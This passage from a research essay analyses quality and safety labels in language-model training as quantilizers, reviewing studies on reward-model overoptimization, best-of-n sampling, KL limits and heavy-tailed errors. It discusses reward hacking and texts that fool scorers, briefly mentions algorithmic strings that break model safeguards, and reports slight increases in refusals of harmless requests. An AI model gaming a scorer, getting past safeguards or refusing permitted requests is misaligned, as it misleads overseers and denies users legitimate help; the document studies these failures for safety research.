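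In one important exception, SafeBeam held up much better on the models with a delayed start when Sam and colleagues used an algorithm to find strings of text that break a model's safeguards. Early labels may therefore make a tag easier to use without making it harder to defeat. An earlier start also means more tagged text, although safety did not rise steadily with the amount.

### Quality labels in larger models

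Other researchers have labelled text for quality to train better models from the same data. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tested web addresses, topics and an educational quality score from 0 to 5 as labels, and found that adding the address made training loss fall faster. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that with finely graded quality scores in front of each document, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without labels. Coarse scores made no noticeable difference.

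Coarse labels carry little information. A token marking the top 5% of texts, for example, carries 0.2 nats per text, as noted earlier. Such a token can still be used to select output, because even this small amount of information can exclude the other 95% of the corpus.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by NVIDIA researchers, reported large gains with only five quality levels. A 30-billion-parameter language model rated documents on writing, expertise, educational value, accuracy and concision, then gave each an overall score. This score became a label from "low" to "high" at the start of the document. The researchers trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch and labelled only the mathematics and code, about 15% of the data.

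The model's average score over eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 35.8 to 50.2. The standard model could use the same prefixes at test time, so the wording of the prompt doesn't explain the difference. In related runs that continued training an existing model, labelled training brought almost no benefit if the user left out the label. This is good evidence that the models had learned to write differently when given the label.

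The labels also helped when introduced late in training, though less consistently. Cui and colleagues used them in further training of a 12-billion-parameter model that had already seen 18 trillion tokens. The resulting model scored 10.3 points higher on HumanEval than one given the same extra training without labels, but 4.7 points lower on another coding test.

In one variant, Cui and colleagues set the top share explicitly. For a set of curated examples, they had the judge compare pairs of documents, turned the results into a ranking, and gave the highest label to the top 15%. An exact model writing freely under that label would therefore make no example more than about 6.7 times as likely as it would be without the label. The average score after this training was 46.1, compared with 43.7 without labels and 45.4 when the judge had rated each document separately.

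For code, a higher quality label did not always produce better results. Cui and colleagues suspect that their judge rewarded conventional, well-organized boilerplate. If so, the model followed the label, but the judge's score was a poor measure of useful code. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and do not measure harms.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model that uses 11 billion parameters per token and was also trained on labeled text. The paper lists labels for the text's type, language, domain and source, but no quality score.

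### Moving the label out of the text

A quality token sits in the same stream of text as the user's prompt, and a long prompt can provide much stronger evidence than the token about what comes next. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, tried to fix this by processing the labels separately from the text. Their larger model, which has 3 billion parameters, uses one network for text and another for labels. The text network can use information from the labels, but the text can't change how the model represents them.

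Castillo and colleagues used labels that describe a passage's meaning rather than whether it is good or bad. They used another model's internal activity to detect features of each passage and grouped these into 844 labels, which they could mark as present or absent. They also spliced together passages from different documents to make the preceding text a less reliable guide and the model more dependent on the labels. The resulting model resisted adversarial prompts that overcame ordinary prompting and other steering methods on open models of similar size. A 400-million-parameter version also beat a model of the same size that had no separate channel.

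This addresses the weakness that the adversarial prompts exposed in 2023, but the effect on the limit is mixed. If two features each appear independently in a tenth of passages, they appear together in one passage out of 100, so asking for both allows a density ratio of 100. The splicing also changes the base distribution, because the corpus now contains sudden changes of subject that human authors rarely write.

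### Harms that the label does not score

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring an unlabelled harm, using web addresses as labels. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, they trained models with 600 million to 8 billion parameters, putting each document's address in front of it for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the rest. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average benchmark score of a standard model that had seen 50% more text.

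They then prompted the 1.6-billion-parameter model with Wikipedia's web address and measured toxicity with the classifier and sampling settings from the 2023 experiment. Toxicity was several times lower than in the standard model's unprompted text. The classifier had played no part in the labelling, so the label did not score this harm. Toxicity fell because Wikipedia contains little abuse, which makes f much smaller than q for this harm.

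Most people would have expected Wikipedia's address to reduce toxicity, so the result is only weak evidence about unseen harms in general. Harms that are relatively common in encyclopedias, such as accurate descriptions of poisons, could become more frequent under the same label. If Wikipedia supplied 0.1% of the corpus, the quantilization limit would allow them to become up to 1,000 times as frequent. The address also reduced toxicity in the standard model, which had never seen addresses used as labels, so part of the effect came from the prompt itself.

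Refusing harmless requests is another drawback that a safety tag doesn't measure, and the evidence on it conflicts. Maini and colleagues tested their models on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and found no overall loss of helpfulness, although their introduction mentions a modest increase in refusals. Sam and colleagues found that, with SafeBeam, models tagged from an early stage refused harmless requests slightly more often, but a larger share of the answers they did give was helpful.

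## How much overoptimization is avoided

A quality token selects text with a high score, and the developer hopes that true quality rises with the score. It usually does up to a point, after which harder selection mainly favors text the scorer overrates, and true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example from best-of-n sampling, where a program draws n answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. They asked a language model what is full of holes but still holds water. The highest-scoring of 10 answers was a sponge, and the highest-scoring of 100 was a rambling description of a tornado. The small reward model that picked the tornado answer scored it almost four times as high as the sponge, but a much larger model that stood in for human judgment scored it far lower.

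### Texts that fool the score

Suppose that texts like the tornado answer make up 0.1% of the base distribution and always get the good label. Their share of the samples is then 0.001/q, which is 2% at q = 0.05 and 50% at q = 0.002. The developer therefore controls how often the model produces them by choosing the threshold. If they had the highest scores, a maximizer would produce only these texts.

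We can extend the example to show true quality rising and then falling. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 100 and an ordinary text's quality equals its score percentile. The fooling texts take up the top 0.1% of scores and are worthless.

| Top share | Samples that fool the score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 49.9 |
| 20% | 0.5% | 89.5 |
| 5% | 2% | 95.5 |
| 1% | 10% | 89.5 |
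| 0.2% | 50% | 49.9 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The last column is 100 × (1 − k/q) × (1 − (q + k)/2), where k is the share of fooling texts. It peaks when q is about √(2k), which is 4.5% here. At q = 0.2%, the model's text is no better on average than unselected text, even though its scores are almost perfect.

Tightening the threshold removes the texts at the cutoff, so it raises average quality only if those texts are worse than the average of everything above them. Average quality peaks where the two are equal. At q = 0.01, the texts at the cutoff are worth 99 and the average is 89.5, so this threshold is too strict. A developer can check a real threshold by having careful readers compare some texts that barely passed with a random sample of all that passed. This detects only mistakes that the readers can recognize.

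Random noise in the score can't cause such a fall by itself. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and an independent error are both normally distributed, true quality rises in fixed proportion to the score, and half as fast if their variances are equal. They attribute the fall in their experiments mainly to reward models scoring text unlike their training data. For example, a reward model might learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping.

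A quality token offers some protection from this, because an ideal model can write only texts that the corpus contains, and the developer can test the scorer on that corpus. But the scorer's training data may include few of the rare texts that end up at the top. Also, if website owners learn what a popular quality classifier scores highly, they may write pages to match, which would make k higher in the next crawl than when the developer measured it.

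### The strength of the selection

KL divergence from the base distribution is the usual measure of how hard a method selects. An exact quantilizer makes every text it can produce 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so its divergence is ln(1/q), or about 3.0 nats (4.3 bits) at q = 0.05.

Best-of-n sampling has a cap on its density ratio too. A text can win only if the program draws it at least once, and the chance of this is at most n times its base probability. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact distribution. If ties and repeated draws are negligible, it multiplies the probability of a text at score percentile u (written as a fraction) by

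$$n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

This equals n for the highest-scoring text. For all n draws to fall below u has probability uⁿ, so the winner's average percentile is n/(n + 1). The average of ln u for the winner is −1/n, which gives the formula that Gao and colleagues use:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

A quantilizer spreads its samples evenly over the top fraction q, so its average percentile is 1 − q/2, or 97.5% at q = 0.05. Best-of-20 has the same largest density ratio, 20, but averages only 95.2%, because 36% of the time none of its 20 draws reaches the top 5%. Best-of-n matches the quantilizer's KL divergence when n is about 54, which raises the average percentile to 98.2% and makes some texts 54 times as likely.

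The table also includes exponential weighting, the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. That row and the column in standard deviations are based on the assumption that scores are normally distributed.

| Rule | KL divergence | Average percentile | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.05 | 3.0 nats | 97.5 | 2.06 | 20 |
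| Best-of-20 | 2.0 nats | 95.2 | 1.87 | 20 |
| Best-of-54 | 3.0 nats | 98.2 | 2.28 | 54 |
| Exponential weighting | 3.0 nats | 95.8 | 2.45 | No limit |

Which rule looks best depends on whether the developer wants to limit KL divergence or the largest density ratio. At a KL divergence of 3.0 nats, the quantilizer has the lowest average score of the three rules. But by the optimality theorem for quantilizers, no rule with the same largest density ratio has a higher average score than the quantilizer.

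The difference matters most when the texts that fool the scorer are at the very top of the ranking. If they are the top 0.1%, they make up 2% of the output of both the quantilizer and best-of-20, and 5.3% of the output of best-of-54. But the quantilizer does worse when the mistakes are just above the cutoff. It multiplies the probability of a text at the 96th percentile by 20, compared with 9 for best-of-20 and 6 for best-of-54. A quantilizer treats everything above its cutoff alike, so it is a poor choice if the scorer is reliable at the very top and unreliable slightly below.

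When the model continues a user's prompt, the divergence and the cap both depend on the share of that prompt's continuations that qualify for the top-quality token. If one in a thousand qualifies, the divergence is 6.9 nats, so even a token with a lenient standard can select strongly among a prompt's continuations.

### Exponential weighting and heavy-tailed errors

Exponential weighting may have no cap on its density ratio if the reward has no maximum. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) points out that even when there is a maximum, the ratio generally grows exponentially with it. For the row in the table above, a text 4 standard deviations above the mean becomes about 890 times as likely, and a text 6 above becomes about 120,000 times as likely.

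A limit on KL divergence doesn't stop a sampler from making a rare text far more likely, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the sampler's and the model's probabilities for each text. Under a limit of 3 nats, a sampler could take a text that the model writes one time in a billion and write it about a sixth of the time. A quantilizer with the same divergence writes it at most 20 times in a billion.

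*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the reward as true quality plus an error. It proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of exceeding a value x falls more slowly than any exponential, some distribution has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the base arbitrarily close to zero. If the heavy tail comes only from the error, that distribution is no better in true quality than the base.

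Their construction takes all outcomes above some very high value t and raises their total probability to c/t, for a constant c. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, so it averages 1.5 under the base distribution. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion texts. Raising their probability to 1% increases the average error to about 16.5, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Moving t to a million and the probability to one in 100,000 gives about the same average error with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. The density ratio above t is 10 million in the first case and 10 trillion in the second.

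A cap on the density ratio rules out both. Applied to the absolute size of the error, the limit on expected cost gives an average of at most 1/q times the base average, or 30 at q = 0.05. For this distribution, the limit is lower, because even a quantilizer that selects exactly the 5% of texts with the largest errors has an average error of about 4.1. So the quantilizer, with 3 nats of divergence, can't reach an average error that another sampler reaches with 0.15 nats. Best-of-n has the same protection, with n in place of 1/q.

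Kwa and colleagues also studied conditioning on a reward above a threshold, which is what an exact quality token does. If the error in the reward is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the threshold without limit brings average true quality back to the base average, because nearly all the texts that pass do so through error. A very strict quantilizer can therefore fail to improve on the base average, even if it does no damage. The table of fooling texts shows roughly the same effect, but it treats those texts as worthless. If their quality were average, the last row would be about 50 instead of 0.

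However, Kwa and colleagues prove that average true quality keeps rising with the threshold if true quality has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it and have very light tails, as a normal distribution does. Independence is a strong assumption, and errors that merely average zero at every level of quality don't guarantee the result. For instance, if the scorer is accurate on excellent and terrible texts but erratic on middling ones, a high enough threshold selects middling texts that scored too high by chance.

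They then plotted the scores that two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores looked approximately normally distributed in most tests. For the larger model, they also used a search algorithm to find sequences with very high rewards. The best had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but a chat model would write it with a probability of only about e^{−1340}. Writing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13 nats from the chat model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. This reward model therefore gave little opportunity for the failure they had proved possible, though a more thorough search might have found better sequences.

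Every text above the threshold gets the same token, so large errors matter for a quantilizer only if texts with those errors make up much of the top share.

### The curves measured in 2022

Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in language models. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality, and called it the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of the larger model's comparisons between pairs of answers. Then they optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score and the gold reward.

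With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The gold reward is set so that the initial model averages zero. The constant α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly overoptimization sets in. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For best-of-n, β shrank steadily as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allowed more selection. In the tests of training data, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

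A move of 3 nats corresponds to d = 1.73 and to best-of-54, well inside the range of the original data. Whether it comes before or after the peak depends on the proxy. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/2β, which gives the share of the maximum gain that a 3-nat move obtains. That share is 80% if the peak is at 10 nats and 91% if it is at 6 nats. If the peak is at 1.5 nats, the move overshoots it but still obtains 83%. The move loses the entire gain only if the peak is at 0.75 nats or less. At this strength of selection, a developer is likely to keep most of the benefit unless the scorer is very poor.

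This reasoning treats the quantilizer as best-of-n. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing different methods by KL divergence, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain and overoptimization. A model can change in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either score. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A quantilizer should resemble best-of-n more closely than reinforcement learning does, since both select from a fixed base distribution by rank, but nobody has fitted the constants for a quantilizer.

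Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. The penalty acted like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this might depend on their settings. They also found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion.

These models are old, but the pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

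### Later work on best-of-n sampling

Recent theory gives a tighter limit on the error when a developer knows how accurate the scorer is on ordinary text. Let ε be the square root of the scorer's average squared error over the base distribution, and let w be the density ratio. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which Huang and colleagues use in a similar way, the average absolute error under any sampler is at most

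$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{E_{\text{sampler}}[w]}$$

For a quantilizer, w is always 1/q, so the limit at q = 0.05 is ε√20, or 4.5ε. For best-of-n, the average ratio is n²/(2n − 1), so the limit is 3.2ε for best-of-20 and 5.2ε for best-of-54. For exponential weighting of normal scores at 3 nats, the average ratio is 400 and the limit is 20ε. If a scorer is typically off by 5 points out of 100, its average error on the selected text could be as high as 22 points with the quantilizer, 26 with best-of-54 and 100 with exponential weighting.

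Huang and colleagues prove that some such loss is unavoidable. If the ideal sampler has an average density ratio of 20, every algorithm falls short of it by at least 1.1ε on some task. Best-of-n comes close to this minimum loss when the ideal sampler's density ratio has a modest cap and the developer chooses n well. When n is too large, the loss can grow in proportion to √n.

Their own algorithm closely resembles the quantilizer. It gives zero probability to texts below a cutoff, and above the cutoff it multiplies a text's base probability by a factor that rises linearly with the score. The density ratio therefore has a cap that grows only in proportion to the strength of selection. They prove that drawing more samples can't push the algorithm's performance below a fixed guarantee.

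They compared their algorithm with best-of-8,192 on school mathematics problems, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to ordinary sampling, while their algorithm left it about the same. With the largest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and their algorithm raised it by 12.4%. Best-of-8,192 applies about 8 nats of selection, so a good reward model can remain useful under much stronger selection than a token at q = 0.05 would apply. This may be partly because the reward models only had to recognize a correct final answer.

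In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-n and some related methods, average true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. A developer who can measure true reward on a sample can therefore search for the best n. The theorem doesn't cover quantilizers, because it requires a smoother change in the distribution. A quantilizer's quality can rise and fall several times as the threshold passes different clusters of misjudged text, so its developer should check several values of q.

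In one test, the proxy score equalled the true reward for most of 60,000 responses to a single prompt, but at the top of the ranking the true reward fell as the proxy rose. A softer version of best-of-n draws n responses and picks among them at random, favoring higher scores. Even when only the top 5% of responses were misjudged, this method raised true reward by about 10% compared with ordinary best-of-n, once n reached about 50. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would draw all its responses from that misjudged 5%. It would avoid the maximizer's worst case but would have done better with a larger q.

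In a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on the preferences of a larger reward model. With some proxies, the true reward showed the familiar rise and then fall as selection grew stronger. With others, it fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. A quantilizer can avoid that loss only by setting q = 1.

Choosing the best of several responses can also fail when all of them are bad. In experiments by Rho and Lee, best-of-n let through more than twice as many unacceptable responses at n = 32 as at n = 1. Requiring the winner to pass an acceptability threshold, and otherwise drawing again or giving up, cut these failures by 70%. Sampling under a quality token has a built-in threshold but no option to give up.

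The newest work asks how much selection a given amount of feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

With little data, extra selection is useless. The paper recommends setting K, the amount of selection in nats, near log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons in the data and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K = 3 requires only about 20 relevant comparisons. In the paper's model, no method can gain more than √(2K) standard deviations, which is 2.45 at K = 3. A quantilizer with an exact score gains 2.06, or 84% of that maximum.

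They tested how the peak gold reward depends on M, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak closely followed the square root of log M for both best-of-n and exponential weighting. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root.

Their results suggest that a token at q = 0.05 selects too weakly to overoptimize a scorer trained on thousands of good comparisons. However, their theory leaves out systematic mistakes. It treats each response's reward as an independent draw, so a family of responses can't all fool the scorer in the same way.

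### Is the benefit just weak selection?

A skeptic could object that a quality token avoids overoptimization only because it selects weakly. Picking the best of 20 random texts also selects weakly, with the same cap on the density ratio, the same exposure to fooling texts at the top of the ranking, and a lower KL divergence. On this view, developers only need to avoid selecting too hard, and the theory of quantilizers adds little to that advice.

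The example with 0.1% fooling texts supports much of this. The best possible quantilizer has an average true quality of 95.5, compared with 93.8 for best-of-n at its best setting, n = 31. Both averages drop sharply if the developer selects too hard. With a cap of 500, the quantilizer does worse than best-of-500, averaging 49.9 compared with 60.5.

The optimality theorem provides a partial reply. A developer who wants a fixed limit on unknown harms gives up the least score by using a quantilizer. At a cap of 20, the gain over best-of-n is a modest 2.3 percentile points, and it is a gain in true quality only if the score is still informative within the top share. Sampling with a quality token also takes less compute than best-of-n, but this is unrelated to overoptimization.

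A quality token compares much more favorably with exponential weighting. At the same KL divergence, exponential weighting's average score is only about 0.4 standard deviations higher, and it doesn't cap the density ratio. It is the worse choice if the scorer's worst mistakes are rare texts with extreme scores, and the better choice if the scorer's errors are mild and unrelated to quality. Compared with reinforcement learning, a quality token therefore avoids overoptimization mostly by capping the density ratio and ignoring extreme scores, both of which best-of-n also does.

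### Measuring true quality under a quality token

No study seems to have measured how true quality changes under a quality token as the threshold gets stricter. The closest evidence comes from code experiments by Korbak and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues, where following the label didn't always produce better programs. Neither study varied the strength of selection enough to plot a curve. Gao and colleagues listed decision transformers among the forms of optimization they had not tested, and suggested measuring the gold reward such a model achieves for each proxy reward requested.

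Marks proposed a related experiment in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. It would repeat a well-known study in which a language model learned to write summaries from human feedback. In the original, optimizing against a frozen reward model, which received no new human judgments, eventually produced summaries that people disliked. Marks wanted to replace the reinforcement learning with a repeatedly retrained quantilizer, like the one in the reward-hack example, and see how quickly and decisively the bad summaries appear.

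Marks expected an exponentially weighted version to overfit much as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty does, but left open how much the less aggressive quantilizer would overfit. If each round trained the model only on the top 5% of the newest samples, three rounds would amount to about 9 nats of selection, so the result would be better evidence about repeated rounds than about a single token.

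To test a single token, researchers could keep the base distribution fixed and score a large set of summaries with a proxy. They could then train separate models with the good token assigned to the top 20%, 5%, 1% and 0.2% of summaries, and have people or a much better reward model judge the output. Sampling at a temperature of 1, without truncation, would keep the sampling settings from adding further selection.

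Part of this question can be answered without training a model. Khalaf and colleagues used 12,600 gold-scored responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The average gold score of the 630 responses to each prompt that a proxy ranks highest is the true quality of an ideal quantilizer with q = 0.05. Repeating this for other values of q would give the whole curve, and the same data would give the curve for best-of-n. Any gap between the ideal quantilizer's curve and that of a model trained with tokens on the same responses would measure the effect of imperfect learning.
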